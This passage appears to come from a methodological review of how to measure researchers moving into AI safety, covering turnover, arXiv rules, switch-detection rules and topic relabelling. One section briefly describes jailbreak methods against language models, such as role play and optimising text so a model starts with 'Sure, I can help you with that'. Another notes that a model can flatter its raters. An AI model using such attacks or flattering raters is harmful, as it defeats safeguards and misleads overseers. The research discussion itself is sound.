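About two thirds were therefore new to computer science on arXiv. Yet roughly three quarters of those who entered between 2010 and 2024 had published somewhere before, most often in computer science. These figures cover different years, so they cannot be multiplied to find how many of the 2025 authors were beginners. The yearly number of entrants with no earlier record grew about 21-fold between 2010 and 2024, compared with 7-fold for those who had already published in computer science. A single medical paper is enough to count as having published before, so the three-quarters figure does not show how many entrants had a substantial record in ML.

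The large share of new names follows almost directly from growth and turnover. If the number of authors has grown by a factor G since an earlier year, and a fraction d of the earlier authors are no longer active, the share of current authors who were not active in the earlier year is

1 − (1 − d)/G.

In Li and colleagues' data, G is 1.98 and d is 56%, which gives 78%, the sum of the first two groups in the table. Such turnover is not new. In *A Population Model for the Academic Ecosystem*, Wu, Venkatramanan and Chiu (2015) found that about half of all newcomers to computer science between 1960 and 2009 never published in the field again after their first year.

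AI safety has grown much faster than computer science, with Silva's count of safety papers rising about 38-fold between 2020 and 2025. If the number of authors grew at the same rate, 97% of the 2025 authors would be new since 2020, even if everyone from 2020 were still publishing on safety. Any field growing this fast would consist mostly of new authors, whether they were researchers who switched from other areas, students or both.

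An estimate therefore needs a comparison field. Computer science as a whole grows too slowly. Li and colleagues found that papers in AI-related categories grew about 10% a year faster than computer science papers in general. Even AI as a whole probably grows too slowly to compare with safety in the narrow sense. A better comparison would be another ML topic that was small in 2020 and grew at a similar rate to safety, measured with the same databases, look-back period and rule for what counts as a switch. If, say, 60% of new authors in both topics had an earlier ML record, safety would be recruiting in the same way as any other popular topic. If the figures were 60% for safety and 40% for the other topic, the difference would need explaining. Using the same method for both topics should also partly cancel errors in the identifiers.

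### Work outside the conferences

Conference data leave out forum posts and many company reports and preprints. For *Understanding AI alignment research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) assembled a much wider collection, including 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum, 707 arXiv papers, 1,326 items from blogs and personal websites, and 372 manuscripts published elsewhere, as well as interviews, wiki entries and newsletter summaries.

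The ratio of forum posts to arXiv papers evidently depends a great deal on how one searches for the papers. Kirchner and colleagues first found three forum posts for every arXiv paper, which would suggest that conference and preprint data missed most of the field. But the number of arXiv papers in their collection dropped suddenly after 2019, and they suspected that they had missed recent work. They trained a classifier on the papers they had and used it to search arXiv's AI category, which added 4,621 more. With these included, arXiv papers outnumber the forum posts by more than two to one. The additions are uncertain, because the classifier was only moderately good at telling alignment papers from the other AI papers they cited.

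Theoretical work tended to appear on the forum, and applied research on arXiv. In a group of papers about training AI agents, the most frequent authors were S. Levine, with 55 papers, and P. Abbeel, with 34, both of whom had established careers in robot learning. In the group on theoretical foundations, the most frequent were S. Armstrong, with 154, and S. Garrabrant, with 95. Another of the top five authors in that group used the pseudonym "Diffractor", which no database could connect to a conference paper.

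Conference data probably undercount field-trained researchers who published only on the forum. Many forum writers worked on alignment from the start and had no earlier ML papers. Others wrote about safety online for years, then took a doctorate in ML, published on ordinary ML topics and returned to safety. Conference data would wrongly show this second group as converts to safety.

For many others, though, the missing posts affect only the starting date. A forum writer whose first conference paper is on safety counts as field-trained with or without the earlier posts. Other gaps cause converts to be undercounted instead. Experienced ML researchers who join a company's safety team and publish only on its website are absent from the conference data as converts. A convert whose earlier ML work appeared only as preprints is wrongly counted as field-trained.

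Conference data therefore probably undercount field-trained researchers in the years when theory on the forum made up much of the field. For recent work, the direction of the bias is less clear, since Kirchner and colleagues collected their data in 2022 and did not trace careers. Counting every post as a paper would make the result depend heavily on a few people who post often, because the five most frequent authors in the theoretical group accounted for up to 45% of the 988 items. It makes more sense to use posts to establish when someone began working on safety and to leave them out of the paper count.

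### Changes to arXiv's rules

Anyone who extends these data beyond 2025 will also have to allow for changes to arXiv's submission rules. Until January 2026, an email address from a university or similar institution was enough to submit a first paper. Jones (2026) reports that first-time submitters have since needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field. According to Li and colleagues, people who have already posted in the same section are exempt if they also have an institutional address.

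This rule treats converts and newcomers differently. An ML researcher who turns to safety has usually posted in computer science before and can keep posting. A student or a neuroscientist with a first alignment paper must find an endorser or a coauthor who can submit it. The share of converts on arXiv could therefore rise in 2026 even if the same people were doing safety research. The effect may be small, because few beginners publish without experienced colleagues. In Li and colleagues' data for 2010 to 2022, only about 9% of first-time computer science authors wrote their first paper entirely with other newcomers.

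In October 2026 arXiv also limited each submitter to two new papers a month. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) calls the limit a stopgap and reports that monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September. Submissions rose again in October, to 42,152, according to *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026), but one month of data can't show how many there would have been without the limit.

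The limit applies to the person who submits a paper, and the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get round it by taking turns submitting. If they do, their papers and author lists will look much as before. People who work alone can't do this and may have to hold papers back for a month or more, which would make arXiv's dates a less reliable guide to which of two projects came first. The limit covers every subject, so it would also affect a comparison topic. The effect of the endorsement rule may not cancel out as well in the comparison, because the rule will affect safety more if safety attracts more people who have never posted in computer science.

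## What counts as a switch

After grouping papers by author and labelling them by topic, researchers must decide what pattern counts as a change of field. A single paper on a new subject is weak evidence of a switch, but requiring several years of work on it would miss recent switches.

Five kinds of rule cover most of the options, and they can disagree about the same person. Take an invented author, Novak, who starts in computer vision:

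| Years | Vision papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2022 | 6 | 0 |
| 2023 | 1 | 1 |
| 2024 | 2 | 0 |
| 2025 | 0 | 2 |

### Five rules applied to one author

The simplest rule counts a switch when an author publishes a first safety paper, which for Novak is in 2023. Venturini, Sikdar and colleagues (2024), in *Collaboration and topic switches in science*, apply this rule to twenty topics in physics, computer science, and biology and medicine. The rule needs little data and gives an exact date. But it doesn't distinguish a single safety paper from a lasting move into the field, and one misclassified paper can produce a false switch. If a classifier wrongly labels 1% of ordinary ML papers as safety, and its errors are independent, an author with twenty ordinary papers has an 18% chance (1 − 0.99<sup>20</sup>) of having at least one mislabeled.

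Another rule, used by Lu and colleagues, labels authors each year by the topic of most of their papers. Novak's label is vision until 2022 and again in 2024, then safety in 2025, but 2023 is a tie. If ties counted as safety, Novak would move into safety in 2023, back to vision in 2024 and into safety again in 2025, which makes three moves in four years of fairly ordinary publishing. *Quantifying the diaspora of knowledge in the last century* avoids some of this back-and-forth by comparing an author's topic in one year with their topic five years later, though an unusual year at either end can still produce a switch.

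A third approach compares safety's share of an author's papers in two periods and counts a switch if the share rises by a set minimum. Novak's share goes from 0 of 6 papers in 2019–2022 to 3 of 6 in 2023–2025, a rise of 50 percentage points. If the data ended in 2024, the later share would be 1 of 4, and Novak would miss a 30-point threshold. This rule works well with uneven years but doesn't give an exact date for the switch.

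Researchers can also measure the distance between an author's earlier and later topic profiles. A profile lists the share of papers on each topic. In the order (vision, safety), Novak's profiles are p = (1, 0) for 2019–2022 and q = (0.5, 0.5) for 2023–2025. Cosine similarity treats the profiles as arrows and measures how closely they point the same way:

cos(p, q) = (p · q) / (‖p‖ ‖q‖) = 0.5 / (1 × 0.707) = 0.71.

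Identical profiles score 1 and profiles with no topic in common score 0, so Novak's distance is 1 − 0.71 = 0.29. Jensen–Shannon divergence instead compares each profile with the average of the two, here m = (0.75, 0.25):

JS(p, q) = ½ Σ p<sub>i</sub> log<sub>2</sub>(p<sub>i</sub>/m<sub>i</sub>) + ½ Σ q<sub>i</sub> log<sub>2</sub>(q<sub>i</sub>/m<sub>i</sub>) = ½(0.415) + ½(0.208) = 0.31.

With base-2 logarithms, this runs from 0 for identical profiles to 1 for profiles that share no topic. Neither measure shows direction, so an author who left safety for vision could get the same scores as Novak. Neither has a natural threshold, so whether 0.29 is a large move depends on how much other researchers drift over the same years.

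The strictest rule requires sustained output, for example at least one safety paper in each of two consecutive active years. An active year is one in which the author published anything, so a year without publications, such as one spent on parental leave, doesn't break the run. Novak published a safety paper in 2025, but neither of Novak's two papers from 2024 was on safety, so Novak had not switched by the end of 2025 under this rule. If Novak publishes a safety paper in 2026, the switch would count and would be dated to 2025, the first year of the run.

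| Rule | Threshold (chosen for illustration) | Has Novak switched by the end of 2025? | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| First safety paper | One paper | Yes | 2023 |
| Majority of a year's papers | More than half | Yes | 2025 |
| Rise in safety's share | 30 points between 2019–2022 and 2023–2025 | Yes | Within 2023–2025 |
| Distance between profiles | Cosine distance of 0.25 | Yes, narrowly | Within 2023–2025 |
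| Sustained output | Two consecutive active years | No | – |

### Adding a topic, visiting and helping

A rise in safety's share of an author's papers does not show whether the author wrote less on other topics. Novak wrote 1.5 vision papers a year in 2019–2022, then one vision paper and one safety paper a year in 2023–2025, so about half of the new safety work replaced vision work. If Novak had kept writing 1.5 vision papers a year and added 1.5 safety papers, safety's share would still be 50%, but Novak's vision output would not have fallen. This difference matters when asking whether other parts of ML are losing people, but not when asking how much safety research comes from ML researchers. Publishing the number of papers on each topic as well as the shares would serve both purposes.

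Scientists normally add topics. In *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* (2019), Zeng, Shen and colleagues studied 3,420 scientists who had each published at least 50 papers in American Physical Society journals. They linked any two of a scientist's papers that shared a reference, then used software to find groups of closely linked papers, which they treated as topics. Most scientists had only a few topics, typically about four when only groups of at least three papers were counted. For half of the scientists, the three largest topics contained over 70% of their papers.

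Zeng and colleagues then measured how often a scientist's next paper was on a different topic from the last one. They found that this probability rose over the past century, while the number of topics per scientist hardly changed. Earlier scientists tended to finish with one topic before starting another, whereas recent ones work on several at once. A scientist who switches often in this sense may never leave a field. By the same measure, Novak's next paper is on a different topic three times out of eleven, and one of those changes is a return to vision.

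A visitor publishes one safety paper and goes back to other work. Novak looked exactly like a visitor at the end of 2024, so some visits can only be identified in hindsight. Visitors matter less in a count of papers, since each contributes only one, but the first-paper rule would count every visitor as having switched.

Some first safety papers are other people's projects. A safety team might need help with image recognition and list Novak as the third of six authors. Collaborators may often draw researchers into a topic. For each topic they studied, Venturini and colleagues took people who had never published on it and counted their earlier collaborations, on other subjects, with people who had. Those with even one such collaboration were much more likely to publish on the topic in the following years than those with none, and the probability rose further with more collaborations. Coauthors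 of highly productive researchers were also more likely to write their first paper on the topic with those researchers.

Many researchers' first papers on a topic have a coauthor who already works on it. Venturini and colleagues point out that the coauthor may not have influenced the newcomer to take up the topic, because people with similar interests also tend to choose each other as collaborators. The newcomer's role in such a paper could be anything from leading the project to running one experiment.

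Jurgens's restriction to first- or last-author papers would remove many minor contributions. If Novak was third author on the 2023 paper, the first-paper rule would then date the switch to 2025 at the earliest. But the restriction also removes people who work on safety full time and whose names appear in the middle of long author lists, as those of engineers at large companies may. A study should therefore report results with and without the restriction, and a large gap between them would be informative.

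### How far researchers usually move

Setting a threshold requires knowing how much researchers usually change topic, because most do to some extent. Jia, Wang and Szymanski (2017), in *Quantifying patterns of research interest evolution*, compared the first eight and last eight papers of 14,715 physicists, using the subject codes that the journals assign. They measured change as one minus cosine similarity, as in Novak's case. Most physicists changed little, a few moved to completely different areas, and the share of physicists fell exponentially as the size of the change increased.

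Jia and colleagues also repeated the calculation after replacing each physicist's subjects with randomly drawn ones. Most physicists then appeared to have changed a great deal, which suggests that real researchers usually choose new subjects close to their old ones. Explaining how an image classifier works is closely related to building one, so in a study of AI safety, a threshold high enough to exclude ordinary drift could also exclude many real moves from vision into interpretability.

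Yang, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *Conservative adventurers have more future academic impact*, argue that one number can't describe such behaviour, because a count of switches gives a jump from acoustics to lasers the same weight as a short step from statistics to ML. They measure both how often and how far authors move, by comparing each paper with the author's previous five. A paper is exploratory if it covers an area that none of those five covered. Novak's 2023 safety paper is exploratory, but the two from 2025 are not, because the 2023 paper is still among the previous five. This seems a fair description of someone who returns to a topic after a short break.

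Distances also become unreliable when authors have few papers. Suppose an author is always equally interested in vision and safety but writes only two papers in each period. By chance, the author may write two vision papers in one period and one of each in the next. This gives a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.31, the same as Novak's, even though the author's interests haven't changed. The average over all possible combinations is 0.28. This is one reason studies set a minimum number of papers. Yang and colleagues require ten, Jia and colleagues sixteen, and Zeng and colleagues fifty, though they found similar results with twenty. In a field as young as AI safety, a minimum of fifty would exclude nearly everyone except senior researchers.

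Changing topic may also put researchers at a disadvantage, known as the pivot penalty after a 2025 paper by Hill and colleagues, and this could affect which moves appear in the records. Zeng and colleagues found that physicists who switched more often received fewer citations per paper at every career stage. Yang and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their physics data, but it disappeared once they accounted for successful scientists being less likely to switch. Those who often switched between closely related areas received up to 19% more citations than others for each later paper.

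Changing disciplines also appears to carry a penalty before a research career begins. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) reports that people who apply for a doctorate in a new discipline are at a disadvantage in admissions. A recommendation from someone who publishes in the target discipline appeared to remove about three quarters of that disadvantage. Those who enrolled were less likely to graduate and no more likely to have exceptional success. Publication records miss most of this, because rejected applicants have no paper in the new field. If established researchers also struggle to publish their first work on safety, the records will show their moves late or not at all.

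### Moves between subfields of AI

Two studies from 2026 apply such measures to computer science. Lu and colleagues use the yearly majority rule with only three subfields: AI, systems and theory. They count 918,862 moves among about 3.7 million authors, so at most a quarter of these authors changed subfield between 1990 and 2025.

Lu and colleagues say that over half of the researchers who changed topic moved into AI, but their figure of 53.81% counts moves, and one person can make several. An author who alternates between AI and systems makes about as many moves into AI as out of it, so alternation alone could bring the share close to half. About 494,000 moves ended in AI and 424,000 ended elsewhere. If all 424,000 were departures from AI, its net gain was only 70,000 moves. The gain was larger if some of them were between systems and theory. Lu and colleagues find a net flow into AI in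 every year, but the share of moves is a poor guide to how many people moved for good.

Lu and colleagues also calculate a yearly inflow rate for AI, which counts both people who moved from another subfield and people whose first label is AI. In a study of safety, this rate would combine researchers who switched into the field with those who trained in it, but the aim is to tell them apart.

Lu and colleagues estimate who is most likely to move into AI, holding other characteristics constant. The probability is highest for people who had published more than about 82% of their peers, and at an academic age of 31.8, meaning 31.8 years after their first publication. They conclude that those who move are mid-career researchers, but most people who have been publishing for 32 years are late in their careers. Either the number or the description must be wrong, so the study doesn't clearly show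 when in a career people move.

*Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* uses distance instead. It takes the 3,000 most productive authors in each of five subfields, including ML, computer vision and NLP. It divides each author's publications into consecutive periods and averages the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the topics of adjacent periods. The median was between 0.25 and 0.30 in all five subfields, which the paper interprets as fairly stable interests. Novak's 0.31 looks slightly above average, but the paper's formula doesn't specify the base of the logarithm. With natural logarithms, Novak's score would be 0.22, which would look slightly below average.

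The study also lists the fifteen most common changes of topic. Most lead into the topic OpenAlex calls "Artificial Intelligence", and only three lead out of it. The net flow into it was 241 from computer vision, 213 from computer networks and 116 from information systems. Novak's move from vision to safety might appear in such data as a move from vision to AI.

### A full design, applied to conferences

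Jurgens's July 2026 study of NLP researchers is the most complete model for a study of safety. It measures where people publish, so it doesn't estimate movement into safety, but most of its steps would work for safety too.

Jurgens begins by selecting people with an established record in NLP:

| Requirement, added in turn | Authors remaining |
|---|---|
| Any paper in the collection | 320,775 |
| At least one paper in 2015–2020 | 50,552 |
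| At least three NLP papers in 2015–2020, making up at least half of the author's papers | 5,403 |
| At least one NLP paper in 2021–2026 | 4,181 |

For each of the 4,181 authors, Jurgens subtracts the earlier share of papers at each of three groups of venues from the later share, then averages the differences across authors. This measure, called the within-author change, excludes newcomers, who could shift the field's totals by preferring ML conferences even if no established author changed where they published.

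| Group of venues | Change, all papers (percentage points) | Change, first- or last-author papers only |
|---|---|---|
| NLP | −8.96 | −14.18 |
| General ML | +8.60 | +5.58 |
| Broad AI | −4.57 | −4.84 |

The gain at general ML venues is about a third smaller for papers on which the person was first or last author, so some of the apparent movement came from papers that other people led. Jurgens instead emphasizes the larger fall at NLP venues in the second column, and suggests that authors choose venues strategically when they have more control.

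This reading may be wrong, because the three changes in the table don't cancel out. They would if each author's shares added up to 100% in both periods, but they add up to −4.9 points for all papers and −13.4 for first- or last-author papers. The most likely explanation is that some authors had no qualifying papers in the later period and received a share of zero for every group. If so, part of the fall at NLP venues reflects people who stopped leading papers, and the gain at ML venues is the better measure of movement.

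Jurgens also tested other dates for the boundary between the periods, using three years on each side. With the boundary at 2017, NLP venues lost 17.2 points while general ML venues gained only 1.7, which again suggests that many authors dropped out of the data. The gain at ML venues grew steadily as the boundary moved later, reaching 9.0 points at 2022. A study of moves into safety that used a single boundary could find a small or a large movement depending on the year.

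The shift was also similar at all career stages, whereas Lu and colleagues report a strong effect of age on moves into AI. The most-cited authors were the least likely to leave NLP venues.

### Movers and stayers

To find out whether authors who changed venue had also changed topic, Jurgens compared movers with stayers. Movers were authors whose share of papers at NLP venues fell by at least 10 percentage points, and stayers were those whose share changed by no more than 5. Jurgens then calculated the cosine similarity between each author's earlier and later topics. If movers had changed topic more than stayers, their similarity should be lower.

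The result depended on how finely Jurgens divided the topics. OpenAlex's subfields could not show most changes of topic, because about 74% of the papers were in the single subfield "Artificial Intelligence". Measured this way, movers and stayers both had a median similarity of about 0.95. Jurgens then used software to sort the papers into 50 clusters by title and abstract. With these clusters, the movers had changed topic clearly more than the stayers, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 4 × 10<sup>−11</sup>).

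Novak's earlier and later profiles are identical, with a similarity of 1, if vision and safety both count as AI, but the similarity is 0.71 if they count as separate topics. Any study of moves into safety therefore needs topics fine enough to separate safety from the rest of ML.

The stayers also provide a baseline for judging distances. ML is changing quickly, so a vision researcher who never works on safety may still have moved from small image classifiers to large models that handle both images and text. Novak's cosine distance of 0.29 would be unremarkable if researchers like that typically score 0.25, but it would be a large move if they typically score 0.05.

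### Adapting the design to safety

A study of safety could adapt Jurgens's method by measuring the share of papers on safety instead of the share at ML venues, and by tracking established ML researchers instead of NLP researchers. One requirement would need to change. Jurgens's final group includes only people with at least one NLP paper in the later period, which removes those who left research. The equivalent requirement for safety, at least one later paper on another ML topic, would also remove the clearest converts, those who moved to safety completely. Requiring a later paper on any subject would keep them.

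Classification errors could also make authors appear to switch fields when they haven't. Jurgens had a language model identify NLP papers without seeing where they were published. When it labelled a paper as NLP, it was right 94% of the time for NLP venues but only 79% for general ML venues. These errors were therefore more common at the venues authors seemed to be moving to, inflating the count of NLP papers there. Similarly, if a safety classifier often mistook ordinary language-model papers for safety papers, authors would appear to move into safety when they began to work on language models.

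Jurgens starts with established researchers and tracks how their work changed, which is slightly different from finding out where safety papers come from. If 2% of 50,000 established ML researchers moved into safety, the loss to ML would be negligible, but the 1,000 new safety authors could make up a large part of a small field. Finding the share of safety authors who switched also requires starting from the safety papers and looking back at what each author did before.

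A retrospective study would naturally start from each author's first safety paper and use their later papers to distinguish visitors, people who added safety to their other work, and people who now work mainly on safety. But most authors started publishing on safety too recently for that. Of Silva's confirmed safety papers, 59% appeared in 2025, the last year of the data. A rule that requires a second active year would therefore exclude everyone whose first safety paper appeared in 2025, including those who have changed field for good. Researchers can put these authors in a separate group until later data arrive, and calculate the share of converts with and without them.

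## Researchers who change topic and topics that change name

Every rule for detecting a switch relies on topic labels, and an author's papers can get a safety label in three ways. The author may take up new problems, such as how to stop a chatbot from helping with a cyberattack. The author may do much the same work as before but start describing it as safety. Or the author may change nothing, while other people broaden the definition of safety to include that work.

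| Event | The research | The wording | The definition of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement | Changes | Usually changes | Stays the same |
| Rewording | Stays much the same | Changes | Stays the same |
| Widening | Stays the same | Stays the same | Changes |

Rewording and widening are both forms of relabelling. When Weller, the invented author, added "safe" to the title of a paper on corrupted inputs, that was rewording. It would have been widening if Weller had kept the old title and a new definition of AI safety had included robustness.

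### How words and definitions change

Rewording is easy when ordinary progress also counts as progress on safety. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared scores on safety benchmarks with general ability across dozens of models, and found that scores on many of the benchmarks correlate closely with ability and computing power. A team that improves a model's general ability can therefore report a higher safety score and present the work as safety research. The paper doesn't measure how many teams do this.

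The use of the word "safety" has also changed. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) examined OpenAI's web articles and publications. In 2019 the word often appeared as part of the name Safety Gym, a set of test environments for learning agents. By 2023–2024 it was far more frequent and often appeared in phrases about risk and governance, such as "safety security committee". A keyword search would count these uses together.

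Fearnley and Habli (2025) argue in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* that the definition of AI safety has widened in two directions. They start from safety engineering, which tries to prevent unacceptable risks to health, property and the environment. They find that AI safety now also covers different kinds of harm, such as systemic injustice and human extinction, and milder harms, such as damage to emotional wellbeing. Their evidence comes from policy documents and selected papers, so it doesn't show how many papers the wider concept adds. The result also depends on starting from safety engineering. Extinction is a recent addition to that field, but it is central to Silva's narrow definition, which leaves out much of the older engineering work.

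A study can largely prevent widening by applying one definition to every year, as Silva does. The problem returns when someone combines figures from studies with different definitions into one trend. Researchers can measure the effect by applying two definitions to the same papers. *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?* (2026) did this with two lists of AI topics, and the longer list raised the number of AI-related papers in its baseline years only from 421 to 431. The effect would probably be much larger for safety, since Silva's screen agreed with only 27.3% of Roytburg and Miller's safety labels.

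### From image classifiers to language models

A researcher might have published attacks on image classifiers in 2018 and on language models in 2024. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe large differences between the two kinds of work.

| | Attacks on image classifiers | Attacks on language models |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A wrong label | A harmful answer, which has no formal definition |
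| What the attacker may change | Each pixel, by a small fixed amount | Any part of the prompt, and sometimes the model itself |
| How the attacker searches | By calculating which pixel changes increase the error | Often by human ingenuity, such as role play |
| How researchers measure success | Error rate | Often the judgement of another language model |

This evidence suggests the researcher has changed topic, because an expert on small pixel changes would have to learn how to define harm, search through text and check whether a judging model is right.

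But Rando and colleagues also treat both kinds of attack as part of one field, adversarial machine learning, whose targets have changed. The basic question is still how badly a model can behave when someone is trying to make it fail. Some techniques also carry over. One attack on language models searches for text that makes the model begin its reply with "Sure, I can help you with that". This gives the attacker a precise output to aim for, much as a wrong label does in an attack on a classifier.

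The change of target was also common throughout ML. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, extracted keywords from 80,814 papers at five conferences. Up to 2022, fewer than 340 papers a year had a keyword containing "language model", compared with 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025. These counts may exaggerate the change, because an older paper might name only the specific model it used. Still, many people with no interest in safety must have made the same change.

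The researcher has therefore taken up new problems without leaving attack research, though Silva's rules would record a move from reliability to safety.

### Two histories of interpretability

Whether an interpretability researcher has changed topic depends on where they started. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes two communities that study the inside of language models. NLP researchers had done so since at least 2016, for instance by using simple classifiers called probes to test whether a model's internal activity contains information about grammar. The other community called its work mechanistic interpretability. Many of its members came from outside NLP, or from outside ML, and worried that AI could threaten human existence.

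An NLP researcher who published work on probes in 2018 and on "mechanistic" probes in 2024 may have changed little except the name. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, many NLP researchers adopted the term "mechanistic" to show they were part of the newer conversation. They also had practical reasons, since charities had given millions in grants for such work and students were keen to do it. The histories of particular methods also became confused. One popular guide credited a 2022 paper with activation patching, which replaces part of a model's internal activity to see how its output changes, although other researchers had applied it to neural networks in 2020.

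A researcher who started in computer vision is more likely to have changed topic. The usual way to explain a vision model's answer was saliency, which highlights the pixels that most affect it. Tracing a circuit, a group of components that together produce a behaviour, was a new approach in vision, and the project that popularised it switched from vision models to language models in 2021. Someone who went from saliency maps to circuits in language models changed both the method and the kind of model they studied.

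The NLP researcher's case is open to dispute too. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports that supporters of the mechanistic approach argue that it gives deeper insight than earlier work. It also reports that academics have not widely adopted the word "mechanistic", which suggests less rewording than Saphra and Wiegreffe describe.

Saphra and Wiegreffe list four meanings of "mechanistic", and two of them would give very different results in a study of careers. In the strictest technical sense, mechanistic work must identify causes inside the model. A researcher who used to look for correlations and now changes internal activity to test its effects has changed method, and a reader could check this in the papers. In the narrow cultural sense, mechanistic work is work from a particular community. Saphra and Wiegreffe assign papers to communities mainly by the lead authors' background and professional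 network. If a study of careers sorted papers by how their authors entered the field, it would find no switches, because an author's point of entry never changes.

### Learning from human feedback

The third researcher trained simulated robots from people's preferences in 2015 and chatbots in the same way in 2024. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces this work to two groups that independently introduced preference-based reinforcement learning in 2011. In this method, a system infers its goal from people's choices between possible behaviours. The name "reinforcement learning from human feedback", or RLHF, appeared about ten years later and at first meant the same thing.

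Later authors often cite a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues as a founding work of RLHF, but the paper used the older name. A search for only the newer name could miss it and make its authors appear to have started years later. On this view, the researcher who now trains chatbots has stayed in the same field while its name changed.

Kaufmann and colleagues, however, use the term RLHF for more than the original method, in which a person chooses between behaviours. The person may also correct the system, advise it or comment in ordinary language. The problems differ too, since a language model can flatter the person rating it and a simulated robot cannot.

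This case is harder than the other two because it depends on researchers' motives. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano defends having worked on RLHF from 2017 to 2020 for the sake of alignment, but rejects the assumption that progress in RLHF is progress in alignment. Two researchers could run the same training procedure, one to test an idea about alignment and the other to make a chatbot more popular. Their methods would look identical, and their abstracts would give only the aims they chose to state. Publication records can show here that the application changed, but not whether the researcher took up safety.

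### Splitting a change into parts

Someone studying thousands of authors can't argue each case this way, but they can calculate how much of a total change comes from a different mix of topics. Jurgens does this for NLP researchers with the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, a method that economists developed to study wage gaps.

Suppose general ML conferences publish a growing share of these researchers' papers. The researchers may be working more on topics that such conferences usually publish, or sending more of their papers on the same topics there. Let w<sub>t</sub> be the share of the group's papers on topic t, and s<sub>t</sub> the share of those papers that appear at general ML conferences. Δ means the later value minus the earlier one, and the other values are from the earlier period. The change in the conferences' share is then

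Δs = Σ Δw<sub>t</sub> s<sub>t</sub> + Σ w<sub>t</sub> Δs<sub>t</sub> + Σ Δw<sub>t</sub> Δs<sub>t</sub>.

The first sum is the effect of the topic mix, and the second is the effect of where authors send papers on a given topic. The third is an interaction, which arises when both change at once. Jurgens calculates the first two effects once with the earlier values as the baseline and once with the later ones, then averages the results, which splits the interaction equally between the two effects.

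Jurgens compared 2015–2020 with 2021–2026, using both OpenAlex's subfields and 50 finer clusters. The figures are in percentage points.

| Venues | Topics | Total change | Topic mix | Choice of venue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLP | Subfields | −1.4 | −3.4 | +2.0 |
| NLP | Clusters | −8.3 | −8.3 | 0.0 |
| General ML | Subfields | +8.0 | +3.3 | +4.7 |
| General ML | Clusters | +11.9 | +6.1 | +5.8 |
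| Broad AI | Subfields | −6.5 | +0.1 | −6.6 |
| Broad AI | Clusters | −3.6 | +2.2 | −5.8 |

Jurgens concludes that the gain at general ML venues came largely from the choice of venue. That choice explains 58% of the gain when topics are measured by subfield, but slightly less than half when they are measured by cluster. The clusters divide topics more finely, so more of the gain counts as a change in what people studied.

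The total changes also differ between the two lists. Dividing the same papers into different topics can't change where they appeared, so the two calculations probably used different sets of papers. Jurgens notes that OpenAlex has no topics for papers at general ML venues. If the calculation with subfields left some of these papers out, the two rows for each group of venues are not strictly comparable.

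### The same calculation for safety

To apply the method to safety, replace s<sub>t</sub> with ℓ<sub>t</sub>, the share of papers on topic t that carry a safety label. The change in safety's share of all papers is

ΔS = Σ Δw<sub>t</sub> ℓ<sub>t</sub> + Σ w<sub>t</sub> Δℓ<sub>t</sub> + Σ Δw<sub>t</sub> Δℓ<sub>t</sub>.

In an invented example, attack research grows from 10% to 20% of all ML papers. The share of attack papers labelled safety rises from 10% to 50%, and no other topic has any safety papers. Safety's share of all papers therefore rises from 1% (10% of 10%) to 10% (50% of 20%). The rise of 9 points has three parts:

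| Part | Calculation | Percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| More attack research | (20% − 10%) × 10% | 1 |
| More frequent safety labels | 10% × (50% − 10%) | 4 |
| Interaction | (20% − 10%) × (50% − 10%) | 4 |

Safety would have gained 1 point if only the amount of attack research had changed, and 4 points if only the labelling had changed. The other 4 points are the interaction between the two changes, because the additional attack papers also receive safety labels at the higher rate. Jurgens's averaging would divide the interaction equally, giving 3 points for the topic mix and 6 for labelling. Researchers should therefore report the interaction separately or explain how they divided it.

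Relabelling may not have caused all 6 of those points, because a change in the mix of topics can have the same effect. Suppose that attacks on image classifiers grew from 9% to 10% of all papers and attacks on language models from 1% to 10%, and that the narrow definition always covers the second topic and never the first. The totals are the same as before, but with two topics instead of one, the entire rise of 9 points comes from the topic mix, because the labelling of each topic has not changed.

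The calculation therefore can't settle the case of the attack researcher, because the answer depends on whether both kinds of attack count as one topic. Software that groups papers by their abstracts may also put similar work into a different group if authors reword their abstracts, which would make relabelling look like movement. It would be better to define topics by methods and experiments, then repeat the calculation with broader and narrower topics.

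### How the subjects within safety changed

The subjects of safety papers also changed greatly between 2020 and 2025. Silva gives the percentages below, and multiplying them by the yearly totals gives the approximate numbers of papers.

| Subjects | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability and understanding | 55.9% (19 papers) | 32.5% (417) |
| Attacks, defences, alignment training and evaluations | 18% (6) | 60% (770) |
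| Agent foundations | 17.6% (6) | 0.6% (8) |

Agent foundations is the theory of how an ideal agent would reason and make decisions. Its share of papers fell because the rest of the field grew, but the number of papers barely changed, although Silva writes that it "almost disappeared". Interpretability's share also fell, even though its output increased about 22-fold. The 2020 percentages are unreliable because that year had only 34 safety papers, so each one counted for about 3 percentage points. Silva marks years with so few papers as unstable.

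Relabelling could explain much of this pattern. Attack researchers who turned to language models would have moved from Silva's reliability class into safety, even if they saw their work as a continuation. Some older interpretability work may also have been outside the safety class. ACL, a leading NLP conference, introduced a track for interpretability and analysis in 2020, yet Silva found only about 19 safety papers on interpretability that year, across the eight of ten conferences that took place. Silva's general ML class includes linguistic analysis, so the model may have placed there studies of how networks represent grammar. If the same researchers later wrote more about how models reason, their similar work could have been classed as safety.

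Researchers actually changing topic would produce the same pattern. Jailbreaks became an urgent problem once millions of people were using chatbots, and researchers could study them without access to a company's training data. Work on attacks and defences would naturally grow faster than work on the theory of ideal agents.

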